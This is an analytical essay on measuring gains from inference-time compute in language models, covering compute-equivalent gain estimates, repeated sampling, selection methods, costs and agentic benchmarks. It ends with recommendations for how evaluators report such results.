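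Whenever an agent tried to finish, Li and colleagues told it to continue until its history reached a set length, then graded its final answer. The set lengths were 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens, except for reasoning, where they were 128,000, 160,000 and 192,000. The results are averages over five models.

| Domain | Shortest | Middle | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 14.3% | 17.0% | 19.3% |
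| Coding | 13.9% | 19.5% | 15.3% |
| Tool use | 45.3% | 42.4% | 36.5% |
| Reasoning | 36.0% | 40.5% | 39.5% |

In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and domain, the longest run scored lower than some shorter one. Li and colleagues found that agents often lost a correct answer as their history grew. Scores also rose and then fell when the agent was asked to summarize its progress. Advice from GPT-5, a stronger model, raised most scores but did not prevent the decline.

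The contrast with the AI Security Institute's results comes partly from how the two studies score runs. McFadyen and colleagues count a run as correct from the moment it first produces a correct answer, so their curves can't go down. Li and colleagues started a new run for each length and graded only the final answer, which is closer to what a user receives. They also made agents continue when they would otherwise have stopped, which few users would do. Their agents were older and weaker, and because they did only one run per task at each length, some of the rises and falls in their results are due to chance.

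Mathematics had no special immunity. Its average peaked and slipped back, as it did in coding, while search gained the most overall.

### Choosing among finished runs

Li and colleagues also gave each model up to four independent runs per task. They report several ways to choose among the runs, but not all would work for a real user. In coding, for example, their "majority vote" counts how many runs passed the benchmark's own tests. Pairwise comparison is the method that can be used everywhere. The model looks at two runs at a time and keeps the one it prefers. The table shows averages over five models, including the share of the gap to coverage that the choice recovered.

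| Domain | One run | Choice among four | Coverage with four | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19.1% | 24.2% | 29.7% | 49% |
| Coding | 16.8% | 25.2% | 30.0% | 64% |
| Tool use | 52.3% | 52.2% | 66.4% | None |
| Reasoning | 38.0% | 42.7% | 58.7% | 23% |

In coding, choosing among four runs raised the average score by half, from 16.8 to 25.2 percent, and recovery was higher than in any other domain. This is a substantial gain, though Li and colleagues emphasize the gap that remains. In reasoning, where the answers are short enough to compare, voting did much better than pairwise choice and recovered 58 percent. In search, voting recovered 57 percent after the model grouped answers with the same meaning. So agentic tasks that end in a short answer can still use voting.

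Tool-use tasks showed no gain. One model's results on them look inconsistent, but excluding that model raises recovery only to 13 percent. Success on many of these tasks depends on whether the agent left a customer's record in the right state, and two transcripts may both seem polite and competent even though the agent applied the refund policy correctly in only one. Four runs were possible only because the customers were simulated.

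#### Patches for real software

Software patches are unusually easy for an agent to choose among because a patch describes a change that hasn't been applied yet. A system can write several, compare them and discard most of them. The coding tasks in General AgentBench mix 50 patch-writing problems from SWE-bench Verified with 80 command-line tasks, so the 64 percent doesn't measure patch selection alone. Sunkaraneni and colleagues selected only among patches. They recovered 78 percent of the gap for one model, about as much as in mathematics, but only 24 to 40 percent for another, depending on how much of the code the judge could see.

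Two faults in SWE-bench Verified make these figures less reliable. Its problems come from public repositories, so a model may have seen the fix during training. A memorized fix raises the score of a single attempt and leaves less for selection to add. Some of its tests also reject patches that solve the problem differently from the original fix, so a selector gets no credit for choosing such a patch.

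### Search that improves only the visible score

In some agentic tasks, checking an attempt requires a long experiment. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang et al., 2026) contains 140 tasks in machine-learning research. In each task, an agent tries to design a better version of one component, such as the method that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The evaluators test the new version in at least three settings, such as different datasets, to see whether the improvement is general. Running all the tasks takes about 700 hours on a high-end graphics chip, an average of five hours per task.

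Feedback from testing their ideas up to three times raised agents' scores 7 to 8 points above their first attempt, on a scale where the best human methods averaged 42.6. For most models, the improvement carried over to a setting chosen to differ from the others.

More intensive search had a different effect on a small set of faster tasks. Lyu and colleagues tried a program that evolves a population of solutions by keeping and altering those that score well. They also tried training the model further on the results of its own attempts. In both cases, the system had access to its scores in two of the three settings, and those scores held steady or rose while performance in the third, hidden setting fell.

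This resembles over-optimization against a reward model, except that the visible scores were accurate. The solutions performed as well as before, or better, in the settings used in the search, but they had become too specialized, as a program can when a model revises it until it passes a few known tests. If a compute-equivalent gain were calculated from the visible score, this specialization would appear as progress.

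Another experiment gave agents more control over their compute by letting them run up to 20 smaller tests, and choose the size of each, instead of three full-sized ones. Four of the five models did worse. The fifth, GPT-5.4, which used little of its compute budget, did better. Tests on small models are a poor guide to what works on large ones, and the agents were bad at deciding which tests would be informative.

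### Which agentic tasks fit the claim

Math word problems probably overstate the inference-time gains available in transactions such as customer service and in machine-learning research that involves intensive search. The case is strongest for transactions, because attempts can't always be repeated safely and, even in simulation, the models could not identify which run had gone well. It also holds for machine-learning research once the search becomes intensive, because a reliable check takes a lot of resources and a less demanding one can mislead.

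Cyber challenges and problems scored by a program contradict the idea that math word problems overstate the gains available elsewhere. An agent attacking a test network can discard failed attempts and gets a clear signal when it succeeds. All ten models tested were still improving at budgets large enough to generate many thousands of solutions to a word problem. These tasks have no short answer to vote on, but they provide better feedback than a model gets when doing arithmetic without an answer key.

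Software repair is more like the second group, at least when the agent works in a copy of the code. Revision and selection both produced gains of around 8 to 13 points that a deployed system could keep. Doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro produced almost no gain, but that is weak evidence against this grouping because it shows only that runs of 16 million tokens were already long enough. Software repair would be more like the first group if the agent worked directly on a live system, where a failed attempt could delete a customer's data.

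## Carrying a compute-equivalent estimate to another kind of task

People often quote a compute-equivalent gain without the benchmark it came from. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review for policymakers, states that 16 techniques applied after training improve a system's capabilities about as much as five times the pre-training resources would. The figure appears to come from Davidson and colleagues, who made the narrower claim that most of the techniques improved results on particular benchmarks more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

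Even a single technique's CEG can vary widely between tasks. Toolformer, one of the 16, trains a model to use a calculator, search engine, translation system and other tools. Its CEG was above 20 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, and above 7 on question answering. On translation it was about 1, meaning no gain.

### What has to be equal

An estimate carries over from one kind of task to another only if five things are similar: the headroom, the share of it that a selector recovers, how fast the score improves with training compute, the compute used per sample, and the model's starting accuracy.

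The first three determine the CEG. If h is the headroom in points, r is the share recovered and s is again the number of points that a tenfold increase in training compute adds, the gain is hr points and

CEG ≈ 10^(hr/s).

Suppose a task has 20 points of headroom and an s of 15. The recovery rates below were reported earlier for open-ended tasks, 15 percent for selecting a draft with a reward model and 40 percent for merging drafts.

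| Share of headroom recovered | Gain in points | CEG |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 | About 1.6 |
| 40% | 8 | About 3.4 |
| 100%, a perfect selector | 20 | About 22 |

A forecaster who used coverage in place of the final score would report 22 for a system that delivers 1.6 or 3.4.

Because all three quantities are in the exponent, moderate differences compound. With 40 points of headroom, 40 percent recovery and an s of 10, the CEG is about 40. Halving both the headroom and the recovery and doubling s reduces the CEG to 1.6.

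The recovery rate may not carry over even within mathematics. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) points out that a reward model trained on one model's solutions often scores another model's solutions inaccurately, because those solutions differ from its training examples. Anyone who reuses a recovery rate should therefore check that both the task and the model generating the solutions are the same.

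Starting accuracy affects how much headroom there is, and for some methods it determines whether extra compute helps at all. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the effect of having a model revise its answers as

change in accuracy = (1 − p)a − pb,

where p is the starting accuracy, a is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and b is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose that a is 10 percent and b is 5 percent. A model that starts at 50 percent gains 2.5 points, and one that starts at 90 percent loses 3.5. The break-even point is a/(a + b), or 67 percent. The same method, with the same skill at correcting mistakes, can therefore help on a hard benchmark and hurt on an easy one.

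#### The cost of a sample

The CEG leaves out the compute used at inference. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, count about six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token the model processes at inference. By that count, training a model on a trillion tokens takes as much compute as having it generate three trillion.

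Three trillion tokens are enough for 100 solutions to each of 60 million word problems if a solution takes 500 tokens, but only enough for 100 agent runs on each of 3,000 tasks if a run takes 10 million tokens. Two techniques with the same CEG can therefore differ 20,000-fold in how many tasks a developer can apply them to before the extra inference uses as much compute as the training run.

Planning for repeated sampling also changes which model a developer should train. A common rule of thumb for efficient training is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter, but it leaves out the compute needed to answer questions. With a fixed amount of inference compute, a model half the size can generate twice as many answers. Roberts and colleagues fitted scaling curves to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and found that the best model under such a limit was much smaller than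 one chosen by the rule, and trained on far more text. They then trained models this way, and these outperformed models that followed the rule.

This complicates the definition of CEG, which assumes efficient training both with and without the technique, because the most efficient model for producing one answer differs from the most efficient model for producing a hundred. An estimate based on adding samples to a model designed to answer once may therefore understate what a developer could achieve by designing the model for repeated sampling. But Roberts and colleagues measured coverage, which assumes perfect selection, so the advantage of small models could shrink with a real selector.

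### Extra inference against a stronger model

A high CEG suggests that a weaker model with extra inference can replace a stronger one. An early and influential paper, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), showed that a small model with extra inference could outperform a model 14 times larger at equal compute, but this held for problems on which the small model already had some success. The best way to use the compute also depended on a problem's difficulty, and adapting the method to the problem made compute use more than four times as efficient as best-of-N.

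Their experiments were mainly in mathematics and compared models from the same family. According to Yang and colleagues, they also didn't count the compute used to select an answer in the same budget as the compute used to generate it.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea more broadly with a benchmark called SELF-POT. They gave extra inference to five models with low prices per token (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Next-80B) and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger Anthropic model, answering once. They fixed the 350 tasks before the test runs: 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming contest problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps, and 30 command-line tasks.

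Each cheaper model first made a single attempt, then worked with up to two or four times that token budget. With the larger budget, it wrote three answers to a mathematics or programming problem, read them all and chose one. With the smaller budget, it wrote two. The system then kept the majority answer in mathematics, or the program that passed the most public examples in programming. Actions in the workflow and command-line tasks had lasting effects, so the model drafted several plans and carried out only one. The researchers counted every model call toward the token budget, including those used for selection.

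DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest single-attempt score of the five cheaper models in every domain. The table shows its best result with extra inference. Costs are averages per task.

| Domain | Flash, one attempt | Flash, extra inference | Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 76.7%, $0.051 | 86.7%, $0.176 | 95.0%, $0.103 |
| Programming | 99.0%, $0.013 | 99.0%, $0.027 | 93.0%, $0.028 |
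| Workflows | 48.7%, $0.020 | 51.2%, $0.020 | 92.5%, $0.097 |
| Command line | 10.0%, $0.307 | 10.0%, $0.363 | 43.3%, $1.930 |

In mathematics, extra inference closed more than half of the accuracy gap between Flash and Opus, but Flash then cost 70 percent more per problem than Opus and was still less accurate. DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours. At that rate Flash cost $0.088 per problem, slightly less than Opus, so a buyer could reasonably choose either.

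In programming, Flash scored 99 percent without extra inference. The score for Opus is misleadingly low because six of its programs used NumPy, a common library that the grading software lacked. With NumPy installed, Opus also scored 99 percent. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 91 to 97 percent with two attempts, but then cost nearly twice as much per problem as Opus. Across all four domains, when a cheaper model scored below Opus, extra inference never brought it up to Opus's score without making it cost more than Opus.

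A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per attempt. GLM-5's output tokens cost less than a sixth as much as Opus's, but its single attempts at mathematics problems cost $0.175 each, compared with $0.103 for Opus. GLM-5 solved 65 percent of the problems in these single attempts.

These results don't give a CEG, because the comparison is in dollars and the models come from different developers. They do test the practical conclusion people draw from one. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once per task, so small differences are uncertain. Flash's gain in mathematics was six more problems solved out of 60, which was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

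#### Mathematics against programming

Averaged over the five models, using a model judge to choose among three answers raised scores by 4.0 points in mathematics and lowered them by 8.6 in programming. Most of the programming loss came from a flaw in the procedure, so the gap is weaker support than it appears for the claim that mathematics is the most favorable case. When the judge failed to return a usable choice, the system submitted nothing, even if all three programs were correct.

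Yang and colleagues therefore tried other selection rules on the same answers. Submitting the first non-empty program whenever the judge failed raised the total from 376 to 437 correct out of 500. Using the public examples instead of the judge raised it to 453. The table compares these results with those for mathematics, counting missing records as failures.

| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
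| Correct with one attempt | 173 of 300 | 419 of 500 |
| At least one of three correct | 209 | 457 |
| Headroom | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Judge, with a fallback | 186, or 36% of headroom | 437, or 47% |
| No judge: vote or public examples | 182, or 25% of headroom | 453, or 89% |

Mathematics had more room for improvement, but the gain in programming was a larger share of what was possible there. With the judge and the fallback, the gains were similar, at 4.3 points in mathematics and 3.6 in programming. Using public examples instead of the judge increased the programming gain to 6.8 points and cut the total cost by 12 to 49 percent, depending on the model.

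So mathematics was not clearly the most favorable domain, though programming's lead is uncertain. Eight mathematics records are missing, mostly because requests to GLM-5 stalled, and they could have raised the mathematics gain by as much as 2.7 points. Yang and colleagues also warn against attributing the differences to any one property of a domain, because difficulty, feedback and method all changed together. Programming also had the advantage, again, of a contest's public examples.

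#### What the agentic results can support

On workflows, drafting two plans lowered the average score by 4.2 points, and drafting four lowered it by 4.6. With two plans, GPT-OSS-120B failed during planning or selection, before carrying out any plan, on 117 of 160 tasks, and MiniMax M2.5 did so on 159, often because they left out the final plan or wrote a tool call where the system expected a choice. Those results are weak evidence about whether comparing plans is useful.

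Flash provides better evidence because its workflow score was high enough to show a change in either direction. Drafting two plans raised the number of completed workflows from 78 to 82. Having Flash review its progress every two steps lowered the number to 55, and this drop remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the command-line tasks, Flash solved three of 30 with or without multiple plans, and the other models solved none, so these tasks were too hard to be useful for comparing methods.

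These results fit the view that inference-time gains are smaller when attempts change the environment. But choosing among untested plans is a weak version of best-of-N, and a developer who could run each plan in a disposable copy of the environment might do much better.

### Models that already reason at length

Many current models reason at length before answering, so a single sample already uses much more inference compute than it did in 2022. In *Think Deep, Think Fast*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested what other inference-time methods add to these reasoning models on mathematics, science and programming questions. They considered only methods that need no trained verifier. Majority voting generally matched or beat more elaborate methods, but none of the methods added much.

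They also compared Llama-3.3-70B with a version further trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The original model stayed well behind even with a very large inference budget, and was competitive only when the budget was too small for the reasoning version to finish. Sampling may therefore help as much as a large increase in ordinary training and still help less than a modest amount of a different kind of training.

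*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* provides more recent figures and a cleaner comparison. It tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, so each served as its own control. It also tested two other reasoning models and two models without reasoning.

On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised scores by an average of 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for non-reasoning models. But the reasoning models started at about 95 to 96 percent and the others at 84 to 90 percent, so both groups closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. On four other benchmarks, where scores were further from perfect, the reasoning models closed 16 percent of the gap and the others 9 percent.

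Reasoning has two effects on voting that roughly cancel. It makes wrong answers more alike, so voting is less effective on problems the model usually gets wrong, but it also makes those problems rarer. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38 to 51 percent with reasoning. Across the two Qwen3 models and five benchmarks, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37 to 14 percent.

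The number of points gained is therefore a poor guide to what voting will add to the next model. The CEG might stay the same, because g/s doesn't change if voting and a tenfold increase in training compute each add a third as many points as before. A forecaster would then see the same multiplier, even though users would notice the improvement much less.

Newer models don't always gain less, however. McFadyen and colleagues found that the direction depended on the benchmark.

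### Where the multiplier loses its meaning

A model close to a perfect score can gain very little from further samples. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 15 attempts at each MATH-500 problem. The score rose from 98 to 99.6 percent, at about 15 times the cost. On HotpotQA, where a model must combine facts from several documents, 20 attempts added 0.4 points for a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The study was small, and it used a second model to choose the most consistent answer rather than a program to count votes, so some of the result may reflect that model's mistakes.

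Converting such a gain into training compute produces an almost arbitrary number. Suppose a model trained with ten times the compute would score 98.5 percent instead of 98, so that s is 0.5. The gain of 1.6 points then has a CEG of about 1,600. If that model had answered five more of the 500 problems correctly, s would be 1.5 and the CEG would be about 12. If it had scored no higher than 98 percent, the formula would give no meaningful CEG.

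The gain is also difficult to measure. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works through a comparison of two models that score 89.5 and 90.5 percent on 200 grade-school problems each. Each score has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.0, so a one-point gain is only a third of a standard error, too small to distinguish from zero. For one point to equal two standard errors, each model would need to answer about 7,200 problems. Testing both models on the same problems can reduce that number, because the comparison then depends only on the problems where one succeeds and the other fails.

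#### Two answers from one curve

Even away from the ceiling, the CEG can depend on the direction of the comparison. Davidson and colleagues note that it is equally valid to ask how much more training compute would match the technique's benefit or how much less would be enough if the model used the technique. The two answers agree only if the CEG is the same for models of every size.

Suppose that models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute score 20, 50 and 60 percent, and that a technique adds 10 points to each. The technique raises the 10-unit model's score to 60 percent, which would otherwise take 100 units, so the CEG is 10. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute between 1 and 10 units, a model using the technique needs about 4.6 units to score 50 percent, only 2.2 times less than the 10 units needed without it. Describing the technique as "equivalent to ten times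 the compute" would therefore badly mislead someone who hoped to use it to train a smaller model with the same score.

#### Tasks that a bare model cannot attempt

The CEG also can't measure some very large gains. Scaffolding is software that connects a model to tools, stores its notes and passes work between copies of it. One system that Davidson and colleagues describe used scaffolding to search for chemical procedures, write instructions for laboratory hardware and synthesize several substances. A language model that can only produce text couldn't do this however large it was, so no amount of training compute is equivalent to the scaffolding.

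For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for many of the scaffolds they reviewed, so an average over the remaining techniques leaves out some of the most important improvements. Mathematics has few such cases, because a bare model can at least attempt any problem stated in words. Estimates from mathematics may therefore understate, rather than overstate, what scaffolding adds to tasks that require action.

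However, much of this benefit comes from access to tools, which an agent has on its first attempt, so it doesn't show whether further attempts would help. In SELF-POT, the single attempt at a workflow already came from a complete agent with tools, and planning several times added little. Scaffolding can make a task possible even when repeated sampling adds almost nothing. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two kinds of scaffold on the same tasks, which would at least give both systems a chance of success.

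### What to report instead of one multiplier

An evaluator should start with the accuracy and compute use of a single attempt by the same model, with the same tools and a reasonable token limit. If that attempt is artificially short, extra inference will look better than it is. Compute should be measured as the amount actually used, since a model may stop well before its limit. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the limit, the measured compute, and the outcome of each selection stage. In their programming tests, that breakdown exposed the submissions lost when the judge failed.

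Evaluators should report coverage and final accuracy separately. They should measure final accuracy with a selector that could work without the answer key, and test a simple selector, such as a vote or a few example tests, before attributing the gain to a compute-intensive judge. For agents, measuring coverage requires carrying out every attempt, not just generating plans.

A net gain can also hide many losses. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts "rescues", where a method replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, separately from "regressions", where it does the reverse. In SELF-POT, when Flash drafted two plans for each workflow, it completed 34 tasks that it had failed in a single attempt and failed 30 that it had completed, for a net gain of four. A user who had relied on the 30 tasks it newly failed would have noticed the change.

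Gain per unit of extra inference is another useful figure. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports the points of accuracy added for each additional 10¹⁵ operations, which doesn't require estimating what a larger training run would have achieved. This figure treats all points alike, but the last few on a benchmark are usually harder to gain than the first few, so it works best for comparing methods on the same test.

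A forecaster who still needs an estimate in training compute should name the benchmark, the models and the range of model sizes used to measure s, and allow for error in s. If the comparison goes beyond the largest model tested, the data directly support only a lower bound. If s is close to zero or a bare model can't attempt the task, the forecaster should leave the CEG blank and report the scores.

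GLM-5's programming results show what such a report could look like. GLM-5 solved 66 of 100 problems in one attempt, at about $0.10 each. With three attempts, it wrote at least one correct program for 88 problems. Using a model judge to choose which program to submit gave correct submissions for 55 problems, at $0.38 per problem, while using the public examples to choose gave 87, at $0.31. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 in one attempt, at about one cent each.
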